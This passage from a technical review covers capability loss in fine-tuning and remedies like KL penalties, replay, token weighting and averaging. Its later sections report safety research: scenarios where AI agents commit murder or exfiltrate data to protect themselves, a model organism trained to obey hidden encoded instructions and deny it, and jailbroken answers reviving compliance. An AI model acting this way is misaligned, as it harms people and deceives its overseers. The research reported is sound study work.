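Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tested a related repair that restored the original directions of each matrix's strongest parts. It reduced forgetting with LoRA and five similar methods. After LoRA training on mathematics, the repair lowered accuracy on the new task by only 1 point in Qwen2.5-7B, but by 27 points in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama model, the new skill depended on the same strong parts as the old abilities.

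### Other restricted methods

Several methods restrict training in other ways. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that trains the strongest parts of the original matrix. OFT rotates the weights instead of adding to them. IA³ only rescales some of the model's activations, and VeRA trains scaling factors for fixed random matrices. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared them after four epochs on 50,000 mathematics examples. Its general score averages results on a test of factual questions, a set of reasoning problems and IFEval.

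| Method, on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.2 billion | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 12.2 million | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 12.2 million | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 11.6 million | 30.6 | 40.7 |
| IA³ | 0.9 million | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| VeRA | 0.8 million | 28.8 | 46.8 |

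LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and lost more, but the comparison was unfair. Every restricted method used the same learning rate, 0.0002, and each result comes from a single run. Training with LoRA on mathematics made the model worse at mathematics, which suggests the settings did not suit LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that ten LoRA-type methods reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable learning rate, and that PiSSA tends to need a lower rate than LoRA. The shared rate may therefore explain PiSSA's collapse.

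Some of the loss also looks like a format shift. In further tests, *PEFT-Arena* found that the mathematics-trained model scored about 12% on WinoGrande with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 50% because each question has two options, so the scorer probably could not parse many of the answers.

VeRA and IA³ preserved the most existing capability, but they gained only 1 to 2 points in mathematics. They could also make a model worse at the new task. A Qwen2.5-7B base model's medical score fell by 17.9 points after medical training with VeRA.

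*PEFT-Arena* favours OFT, but Li, Lu and Liu found no consistent advantage for it when they tuned the learning rate for each method and averaged three runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples and measured forgetting by the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. After programming training on Llama, Wikipedia loss rose by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA. However, PiSSA also learned more than LoRA, scoring 40.5% against 37.0% on a stricter version of HumanEval, so these figures do not compare forgetting at equal gains in programming. The study did not include full fine-tuning.

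Such careful tuning is rare. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers that propose restricted methods, and only seven clearly documented using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three options.

Training a few selected weights may protect old knowledge better than LoRA does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter base model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. They then taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time. For each batch, they updated only the 500 slots that the batch used most heavily compared with ordinary text.

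The score on a separate test of factual questions fell by 11% for the model with the memory, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The model with the memory also learned more of the new facts. The main runs used a different optimiser for the memory, but its advantage remained when all methods used the same one. But the memory has to be part of the model from pretraining, so the method can't be applied directly to an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

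## How well do replay, drift penalties and token weighting work?

Combining a drift penalty with replay removed most of the capability loss in experiments by Riemer and colleagues, and the models still learned the new tasks equally well. A drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original outputs, and replay mixes examples of earlier or general material into the fine-tuning data. Few studies have compared these remedies with lowering the learning rate, which can reduce the loss more than any of them.

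### Penalising drift

KL-regularised SFT adds the divergence from the original model to the ordinary loss:

$$L_\beta(\theta) = L(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the SFT loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty.

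Riemer and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$, with and without replay, on the same Qwen2.5 models and writing tasks as in their baseline. Each cell gives the average loss in points on the six general benchmarks, then the gain on the new task. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Replay examples per training example | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4, 2.5 | 8.4, 2.7 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0.0, 0.7 |
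| 1 | 5.4, 2.4 | 2.8, 2.6 | −0.1, 1.5 | −0.2, 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.6, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.7 | −0.1, 1.7 | −0.1, 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.7 | 0.1, 1.6 | 0.2, 0.4 |

(For three replay examples without a penalty, the paper prints an average gain of 2.7, but the gains of its four models average 2.5.)

Without replay, the weakest drift penalty almost halved the capability loss without reducing how much the models learned. With $\beta = 0.01$ the capability loss nearly disappeared, but the gain on the new task fell by more than a quarter. With $\beta = 0.1$ the models lost no capability but learned little of the new task.

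The penalty interferes with learning because it applies to the new task's prompts, where the model is supposed to change. It does not measure drift on coding or general knowledge. It probably protects those abilities indirectly by limiting how much the weights change overall, but the experiment did not test this.

The drift penalty requires running the original model on every example. In full fine-tuning, this multiplies the computation by about 1.5 and takes memory for a second copy of the model. LoRA doesn't need the second copy, because the original weights are already in memory and the software can switch the correction off. The original model still has to process each example separately, however, because the correction changes the model's intermediate results. This counts against Riemer and colleagues' argument that the extra computation is also small with LoRA.

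Lin and colleagues found almost no benefit from a KL penalty when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on medical calculations. They used three learning rates, and the results with $\beta = 0.001$ were very close to those of ordinary SFT. In the writing experiments, however, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.7 points with the same $\beta$, compared with 14.4 without the penalty.

The disagreement may arise partly because Lin and colleagues approximated the divergence. The strength of the penalty at a given $\beta$ also depends on whether the software sums or averages each term over the tokens. They tried only one value of $\beta$, so their result does not rule out a benefit from a stronger penalty.

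### Replaying web text

Most developers keep their models' original training data secret, so Riemer and colleagues replayed text from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, instead. They trained the models to predict each next token in passages of up to 512 tokens, much as in pretraining.

One web passage per training example reduced the average loss from 15.4 points to 5.4, with almost no change in the gain. Adding more passages helped little. Among the settings that kept the full gain, three passages per example with $\beta = 0.001$ worked best, with an average loss of 2.0 points. The largest model still lost the most, but its loss fell from 20.9 points in the baseline to 3.8.

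Replay increases training computation in proportion to the text it adds. One passage per example doubles the computation, and three quadruple it. With $\beta = 0.001$, one passage reduced the capability loss to 2.8 points. Using three instead reduced it by less than a point more and took twice the computation.

All these runs used a learning rate of 0.0001. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the loss in their experiments by changing the learning rate and batch size, so gentler settings might have prevented much of the same loss here with less computation. The experiment does not show how much further replay or a penalty would reduce the loss in a well-tuned run.

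Replaying web text can also make forgetting worse. In an experiment described in *Forgetting in Language Models*, researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are secret, so the researchers replayed text from the pretraining data of Olmo 3. When they trained the model to predict the next token of this text, it forgot more than it did without replay.

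The same text was very effective when the researchers used it to measure drift:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)_{\text{replay text}}$$

This penalty almost eliminated the forgetting. The researchers suggest that next-token training made the model learn Olmo's text as another new subject, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. Because the penalty applies to other text, the model can still change on the new task. However, all three tests of forgetting were multiple choice.

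This may be compatible with the benefit of web text in the writing experiments. Those models lost so much without replay that web text could do some harm and still help overall. Such harm could also explain why a loss of 4 to 5 points remained however many passages the models trained on. But the two studies used different models and tests, so this is only one possible explanation.

Replay may also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that Kotha and Liang found, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), that replaying general pretraining data during mid-training made learning the target task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training, so a run on 1,000 examples may not benefit as much.

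### Replay that the model writes itself

A model can also write its own replay text. If text $z$ comes from the original model, the average next-token loss on it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(z)\big] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_0)$ does not change during training, so ordinary SFT on this text is a noisy form of the drift penalty. On average, this training has no effect at the start, when the two models are identical, and it pulls the model back more strongly as the model drifts.

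Varied text is hard to get. Instruction-tuned models learn to write replies, not user prompts, so it is hard to collect prompts that cover everything the model can do. *Forgetting in Language Models* avoids prompts by giving Llama only the marker that begins a document and letting it continue. The first three samples were the start of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and a Python program. A KL penalty on text of this kind worked as well as one on Olmo's data.

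Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but could not get enough diversity for it to help meaningfully. They don't describe how they generated the text. If they prompted the model for examples, narrow prompts could explain the lack of variety. Self-generated replay also trains on single sampled tokens, which is noisier than a KL penalty that uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token. Only a test of both methods on the same model could show whether the lack of variety or the noise mattered.

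Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replay old prompts with new answers written by the model being trained. They trained three instruction-tuned models on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings and completing code, with 5,000 examples per task. After each task, the current model answered prompts from the earlier tasks. A scorer ranked the answers, and the researchers added the best ones to the data for the next task. At the smallest setting, they added 50 replayed answers, equal to 1% of the new task's dataset.

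The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary replay uses the original training answers. SDFT is the self-distillation method described earlier.

| Method | Average score just after learning a task | Average loss on earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 67.7 | 10.9 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary replay | 68.8 | 3.4 | 65.9 |
| On-policy replay, scored by each task's own metric | 69.7 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
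| On-policy replay, scored by the model's confidence | 69.2 | 1.8 | 67.7 |
| SDFT | 63.8 | 1.2 | 62.7 |

The final averages here are the means of the eight published task scores, because some of the paper's overall averages do not match those scores. The first column can be calculated from the other two.

On-policy replay caused about 40% less forgetting than ordinary replay, and the model learned each task at least as well. SDFT caused the least forgetting, but the model learned less, mainly because it did badly at summarising meetings. In the other two models, on-policy replay gave a final average (using the task's own metric) less than a point higher than ordinary replay did. With a replay budget of 10%, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 0.7 points with on-policy replay and 1.4 with ordinary replay, but its overall accuracy was practically the same.

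The quality of the replayed answers matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the best-scoring answers with the worst from the same pool, the capability loss in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which was worse than with ordinary replay. The model wrote both sets of answers, so this comparison shows the effect of quality. It does not test their conclusion that the benefit comes from the on-policy distribution and not from quality alone.

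Scoring by confidence doesn't require correct answers, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. On one arithmetic task, Qwen3-8B finished at 62.2% with this scorer and 69.8% with the task's own metric.

These experiments measured forgetting only on the tasks taught in the sequence. A developer who fine-tunes a finished assistant usually doesn't have the prompts it was trained on, and would need a broad substitute for them. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an easier case, because the post-training data for the model being adapted, Nemotron 3 Super, is public. The developers could replay some of the original examples along with new ones generated by the unmodified model.

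### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Token weighting needs no extra text. It reduces the influence of training tokens that the model finds improbable, because these produce the largest gradients. Lin and colleagues propose a version called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). If the model gives the correct token at position $t$ a probability of $p_t$, TALR multiplies that token's ordinary loss by the weight

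$$w_t = \max\big(p_t^{1/\tau},\, 0.01\big)$$

and then averages the weighted losses over all the answer tokens in the batch. The software recalculates the weights at every step and treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. It sets the temperature $\tau$ to the median of the examples' average losses, so the weighting adapts to how hard the batch is.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In ordinary SFT, the gradients on their scores are proportional to $1-p$, or 0.1 and 0.9, so the improbable token's gradient is nine times as large. TALR gives the tokens weights of 0.81 and 0.01, which changes the gradients to 0.081 and 0.009 and makes the probable token's gradient nine times as large instead.

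The improbable tokens are often the ones the model needs to learn. In one medical example, the model gave a low probability to the factor for converting one drug dose into another. TALR works only if the model eventually learns such tokens. Qwen3-4B reached 58.3% on the medical task with the adaptive temperature, but never scored above 21.7% with $\tau$ fixed at 1.

Lin and colleagues compared TALR with L2 regularisation, model averaging, FLOW and LoRA. L2 regularisation penalises the squared distance of the model weights from their starting values. Model averaging mixes the original and fine-tuned weights. FLOW gives less weight to whole examples that are hard for the model, and it sets these example weights once, before training. The table averages the results of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 10,100 medical calculations with written reasoning. The general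 score averages IFEval, GSM8K and, for the two Qwen models, HumanEval.

| Method | Medical task, rate 0.000001 | General score | Medical task, rate 0.000005 | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Model averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
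| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than ordinary SFT but learned the medical task slightly less well. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate kept 19 points more than TALR had at the higher rate, and scored only 0.8 points below it on the medical task. Lowering the learning rate therefore preserved much more general ability than changing the token weights did. At the lower rate, TALR scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary SFT on general ability but 3.3 points lower on the medical task.

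TALR's strongest result was with Qwen3-4B at the higher learning rate, where it beat ordinary SFT on both the medical task (58.3 against 57.8) and general ability (61.4 against 54.3).

The LoRA results are unreliable. The baselines apparently used the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a much higher one. Gemma 3 4B also had the same general score, 12.41%, after LoRA training at both rates, which looks more like a set-up fault than forgetting.

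Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer small steps. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, their upper bound on the damage elsewhere is

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above.) Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound allows some loss even at a very low rate. By a related result, the largest safe step shrinks as the examples contain more improbable tokens. This fits what they saw when they trained models to classify shopping results. Models that learned only the labels tolerated a higher rate than models that also learned written reasoning.

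The learning rate can also be too low. When the team trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on mathematics, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance, and a rate ten times lower limited learning of the new task.

The medical runs lasted 20 epochs, or about 12,600 steps. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of tokens with a probability below 5% fell almost to zero by the second epoch. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that TALR does not stop a model from learning such tokens, but a run of a few hundred steps might end before the model has learned them.

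Low-perplexity token learning, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further and leaves improbable tokens out of the loss. They found that this protected other abilities about as well as training on answers written by a language model. The drawback is that the model never trains directly on the omitted tokens, which may include facts it lacks. Lin and colleagues tried something similar, ignoring every token with a probability below 20%. The share of tokens above that threshold grew from the first epoch to the second, so learning the easier tokens made some of the harder ones more probable.

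### Combining the old and new models

Averaging is a remedy that a developer can apply after training. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With LoRA, this simply multiplies the correction by $\alpha$.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why averaging can help. Fine-tuning moved its weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which reduced the new loss from 0.5 to zero and raised the old loss from zero to 1.26. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives (0.25, 0.25), where the new loss is 0.125 and the old loss is 0.32. The averaged model therefore keeps three quarters of the improvement in the new loss, with a quarter of the increase in the old loss.

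In the medical experiment, averaging also preserved much more general ability than ordinary SFT at the higher rate (64.4 against 38.1), but the score on the new task fell from 55.8 to 40.1. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored higher on both. A larger $\alpha$ might have kept more of the gain on the new task, and a developer can test many values without retraining.

Tang and colleagues' method, SFT-as-Context, uses the original and fine-tuned models together without changing either. The fine-tuned model answers the query first. The original model then writes the final response, given the query, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

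| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Both, with SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| MathIF, all rules obeyed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Questions within a conversation, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Reply in the language of the meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

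On average, the combination kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and stayed within 2.2 points of the original models on general abilities, though the gap was larger on some tests. It could also use both models' strengths in one response. On MathIF, it solved the problem and followed all the rules 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for always choosing the better of the two models' separate answers.

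When the fine-tuned nutrition models received their own answers as context, they still recognised only 17.9% of non-food inputs, compared with 98.0% for the combination, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Averaging the two models' token probabilities also worked poorly, because the fine-tuned models gave stock English words such as "contributes" such high probabilities that these words were often still chosen after averaging.

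The second response added at most 13% to the number of generated tokens in mathematics and coding, and up to 198% in nutrition, where the first answers were short. These percentages understate how many extra tokens are generated for simple queries. To answer a question within a conversation, the fine-tuned coding models wrote about 13,000 tokens on average, and the original models then added 41. Using only the original model would have avoided the long first answer. The operator also has to run two models instead of one.

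SFT-as-Context can also pass on harmful behaviour. Tang and colleagues took models that another developer had modified to stop refusing harmful requests and used their answers as context for the original models. The original models complied with 17% of harmful requests without this context and 62% with it, compared with 71% for the modified models. The method also does not repair the fine-tuned model, so it does not help a researcher who needs a model organism with its other abilities intact.

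### Comparisons at equal gain

A remedy can appear to reduce forgetting just because the model has learned less. The last column of the table shows whether each comparison avoids this problem.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Price | Equal gain on the new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate (Lin and colleagues) | General score of 69.2 instead of 38.1 | May need more steps | Nearly: 53.4 against 55.8 |
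| KL penalty on new prompts, β = 0.001 (Riemer and colleagues) | Loss of 8.4 points instead of 15.4 | Running the original model on each example | Yes, approximately |
| The same penalty, β = 0.01 | Loss of 1.2 points instead of 15.4 | The same | No: 1.8 against 2.5 |
| One web passage per example | Loss of 5.4 points instead of 15.4 | Twice the computation | Yes, approximately |
| Three web passages and β = 0.001 | Loss of 2.0 points instead of 15.4 | At least four times the computation | Yes, approximately |
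| KL penalty on general or self-written text (*Forgetting in Language Models*) | Almost no loss on multiple-choice tests | Processing the extra text with two models | Only in very small models |
| On-policy replay (Chen and colleagues) | Loss of 2.0 points instead of 3.4 with ordinary replay | Old prompts, new answers and a scorer | Yes, approximately |
| TALR, higher learning rate | General score of 50.2 instead of 38.1 | Slower learning of improbable tokens | Only in Qwen3-4B |
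| Weight averaging, higher learning rate | General score of 64.4 instead of 38.1 | Extra testing to choose α | No: 40.1 against 55.8 |
| SFT-as-Context (Tang and colleagues) | General abilities within 2.2 points of the original on average | Two models for every query | Nearly: 92% of the gain |

Only *Forgetting in Language Models* includes experiments designed to compare models at equal gain. In one, the researchers trained models with 6 million parameters on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate without the forgetting that rate otherwise caused.

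In the other studies, gains were equal only by chance, if at all. Lin and colleagues compared a drift penalty with ordinary SFT at a low learning rate, but they tried only one value of $\beta$ and found almost no difference. No study of an instruction-tuned model with a billion parameters or more compared replay with SFT tuned for retention. The remedies would be most useful for tasks like the bar exam, where Joshi and colleagues still measured a loss of 9.9 points after careful tuning, but none of these studies tested them on such a task.

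## What did a re-test of one published alignment model find?

Alignment training made a published version of Qwen3-32B take far fewer harmful actions in tests, but its score on hard science questions fell from 70% to 46%. De la Fuente and Conmy found the loss when they re-tested the model, which Li, Wichers and colleagues had released with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They prevented nearly all of the loss by adding about 3,000 replies from the original Qwen3-32B to the training data.

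### What the training was for

Developers cannot write training examples for every situation a model will meet, and the examples they do write often fit more than one motive. Li, Wichers and colleagues therefore add a stage called midtraining before fine-tuning. In midtraining, the model trains on synthetic documents about a specification, which is a written statement of the values it should hold. The model then goes through alignment fine-tuning, which is SFT on replies that act on those values. The documents are meant to determine which motive the model learns from the replies.

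One of the original experiments fine-tuned models on a harmless preference for cream cheese, after midtraining on documents that connected cream cheese either with affordability or with America. If the method works, the same fine-tuning data should make one model value affordability and the other value America. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on six models as closely as the released material allowed. In six of the twelve comparisons, fine-tuning strengthened the intended value more in midtrained models than in others. The effect was marginal in a seventh comparison, and the other five showed no clear effect.

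The Qwen3-32B experiment had a more practical aim. Its specification was a philosophy centred on impermanence, and the tests measured self-interested harm by AI agents. Presumably a model that accepts its own ending has less reason to hurt people to prevent it. Claude Opus wrote 9,963 training examples, each with reasoning and a reply that applied the philosophy to a prompt. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reused the method for other values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They describe generating prompts in relevant domains, steering a model's answers towards the chosen value, and discarding answers that did not reflect it.

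The table compares the rates of harmful actions that Li, Wichers and colleagues published for the test scenarios with the rates Baines and colleagues found when they re-tested the released models.

| Model and measurement | Original | Alignment fine-tuning only | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, published | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, repeated | 51% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, published | 68% | 48% | 5% |
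| Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | 67% | 48% | 3% |

The main result holds up well. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone achieved most of the reduction in harmful actions, while in Qwen2.5-32B most of it required midtraining. The benefit shrinks when some of the fine-tuning data contradict the specification. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining. Without midtraining, it reached 65%, close to the original model's rate.

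### The fall on GPQA

De la Fuente and Conmy say that Li, Wichers and colleagues did not report any capability evaluations of these models. The two researchers tested the models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The original Qwen3-32B scored about 70%, the released model without midtraining 46.0%, and the one with midtraining 56.6%.

The 24-point fall is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 5 points even without pairing the answers. The 10.6-point gap between the two released models is weaker evidence, because it is only about twice its standard error and each model comes from a single training run.

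The midtrained model's better result is surprising because it had trained on more text from another model. The documents may have made Claude's way of applying the philosophy more familiar, so that fine-tuning had less to change. De la Fuente and Conmy did not study the midtraining stage, so this is only a guess.

To look for the cause, they trained Qwen3-32B themselves on the same 9,963 examples, using LoRA with rank 64, a learning rate of 0.0001 and one epoch (about 312 steps). The resulting model scored 48.0%. Li, Wichers and colleagues had also mixed in some general instruction data, and training on a reconstruction of that mixture raised the score to 51.0%. The loss is therefore not specific to the released model.

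An empty reasoning block does not explain this model's loss either, though it caused much of Qwen3-8B's loss in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. The general instruction examples contained no reasoning, so they could have trained the model to leave the block empty if the researchers had formatted them like the other examples. But the model that scored 48.0% trained only on Claude's examples, all of which included reasoning.

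Qwen3-32B lost less capability when it was trained on philosophical answers it had written itself. Its GPQA score fell by about 9 points, to 60.6%, compared with a fall of 22 points after training on Claude's answers. However, it also learned the behaviour less well from its own answers. It took harmful actions 12.1% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% after training on Claude's, so weaker learning may account for part of the smaller loss.

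GPQA is the only capability test they report for Qwen3-32B. In their smaller rewriting experiment, the effect of the writer appeared on only some tests, so other tests might show a smaller loss here, or a different kind of loss.

### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

Full fine-tuning on Claude's examples, at a learning rate of 0.00001, gave a similar score of 50.5%. About 71% of the responses in that run contained a final answer, compared with about 98% for the original model.

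By these figures, each model was right on about 71% of the questions it finished. But the fine-tuned model had mostly finished the easier questions, and de la Fuente and Conmy found that the original scored higher on those same questions. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model less accurate as well as less likely to answer.

A higher limit on response length would not have helped the fine-tuned models, because their accuracy stopped rising well before the limit. When they gave an answer, they gave it quickly. The original model's accuracy was still improving at the limit.

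The failure to finish seems to come from Claude's reasoning rather than the philosophical subject matter, because a model trained on Qwen3-32B's own philosophical answers got stuck on only five of the 198 questions.

### Mixing in the student's own replies

The most successful remedy was a form of replay. Before any training, Qwen3-32B answered 2,956 generic prompts, unrelated to the philosophy, with its usual long reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy shuffled these replies in with Claude's examples, and the replies made up about 23% of the training data.

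They compared this with several alternatives. The table's last column averages the rates of harmful action in two kinds of simulated scenario, murder and exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission).

| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Claude's examples | 48.0% | 2% to 3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with the student's replies | 68.7% | 4.0% |
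| Claude's examples first, the student's replies afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Sonnet's replies | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude's examples, with the 5% least expected tokens masked | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| The same masking, mixed with the student's replies | 65.7% | 14.0% |

Mixing in the student's replies restored almost all of the lost GPQA score and kept nearly all of the improvement in behaviour. This result is averaged over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on GPQA. Several of the other results come from single runs, and the researchers did not measure all of them in the same session, so small differences between rows mean little. The results also depend on the grader, since GPT-4.1, which the researchers used at first, flagged about twice as many murders as the grading system they settled on.

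The extra examples required a moderate amount of added computation, since they increased the number of training steps by about 30% and the student had to write the replies first. Replay also worked in a single run with full fine-tuning, where it raised the GPQA score from 50.5% to 65.2% and the share of responses with a final answer from 71% to 96%. The rate of harmful actions in that run was 4.8%.

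With replies from Sonnet, another Claude model, in the mixture, the student model gave a final answer to only 52.5% of the GPQA questions, against 99.0% with its own replies. Sonnet had answered the same prompts with long reasoning, so the prompts and the presence of long reasoning cannot explain the benefit of the student's own replies. De la Fuente and Conmy had predicted this failure and registered the test in advance. It was a single run, however, and replies from a model more like the student might do better.

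Masking improbable tokens helped less. The researchers scored every token in Claude's examples with the original model and left the least probable 5% out of the loss. This recovered about 15 points with LoRA but only 6 with full fine-tuning. Combining masking with replay did no better on GPQA than replay alone and left more harmful behaviour.

None of these runs tested whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the loss. The full fine-tuning run used a rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 32, close to the settings that avoided most of the loss when Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-32B still lost about 20 points on GPQA. It may need even smaller updates, or training on another model's long reasoning may do harm that small updates cannot prevent. Comparing lower rates at the same level of harmful behaviour would help to separate these explanations.

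Replay may also protect reasoning on some prompts better than on others. De la Fuente and Conmy warn that a model trained on its own replies to generic prompts could keep its reasoning on those prompts and still reason badly on prompts like the philosophical ones. They did not test this, but most students in the two-mode experiment in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* ended up with a similar split.

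### Behaviour that wears off

When the student's replies came after Claude's examples instead of being mixed in with them, the GPQA score recovered completely, but the model again took harmful actions at about its original rate. This run was part of an earlier series and did not start from the same trained model as the others, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The likely reason is that training on the student's own replies moves the model back towards its original state, including its original behaviour. Claude's examples counteract this if they are in the same mixture.

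De la Fuente and Conmy then tested whether the two released models keep their improvement in behaviour after further training unrelated to alignment. They trained both on generic prompts with the student's own answers. In both models, the GPQA score rose while harmful actions became more common. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run, but the difference is large. This durability may be the main advantage of midtraining for Qwen3-32B, where it did little to reduce harmful actions directly.

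Model organisms can lose their trained behaviour in the same way. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and to deny doing so. The model followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions at first, but about 8% after further training on 500 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca.

The model might have lost the ability to decode the text rather than the habit of obeying. To check this, the re-test used a model trained never to say the word "smile", a task that requires no decoding. After further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. In a smaller Llama model, neither a higher LoRA rank nor merging the trained correction into the weights before the further training prevented the loss.

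A reader of the post by Basani and colleagues suggested that the Alpaca answers contributed to the erosion, because the student would not have written them itself and its weights had to change more to fit them. This may have made the erosion worse but cannot fully explain it, since Qwen3-32B lost much of its trained behaviour after training on its own answers.

The best order may also depend on the purpose of the training. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026) trained unwanted behaviours out of a model. Briefly training the model on its own answers afterwards restored much of its mathematical ability, and little of the unwanted behaviour returned. One form of mixing did worse than applying no remedy.

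All these experiments used further SFT. Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether the behaviour or the recovered capability would survive it. Baines and colleagues describe conflicting evidence from other midtraining studies. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements in behaviour can last through reinforcement learning, but Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

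Their own experiment gives some reason for caution. They used midtraining to teach a Gemma model a charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then trained it on cases where the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. On new cases where the charter required a more expensive crew, midtraining raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34% if the second stage was SFT, but by only 8% if it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

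## Do safety studies report the capability they lose?

Only some safety studies report the capability they lose. No one appears to have systematically counted how many AI safety papers test a model's general abilities before and after fine-tuning it.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) comes closest to counting how many safety studies report capability. It lists what eleven earlier papers on model organisms measured. All eleven reported how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but only four reported a test of knowledge. Four gave partial evidence about general chat ability, and none measured it fully. Six reported neither knowledge nor chat ability. The list is weak evidence about safety research as a whole, because the researchers chose the papers themselves and were arguing that model organisms need more testing. It also doesn't cover mathematics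 or instruction following.

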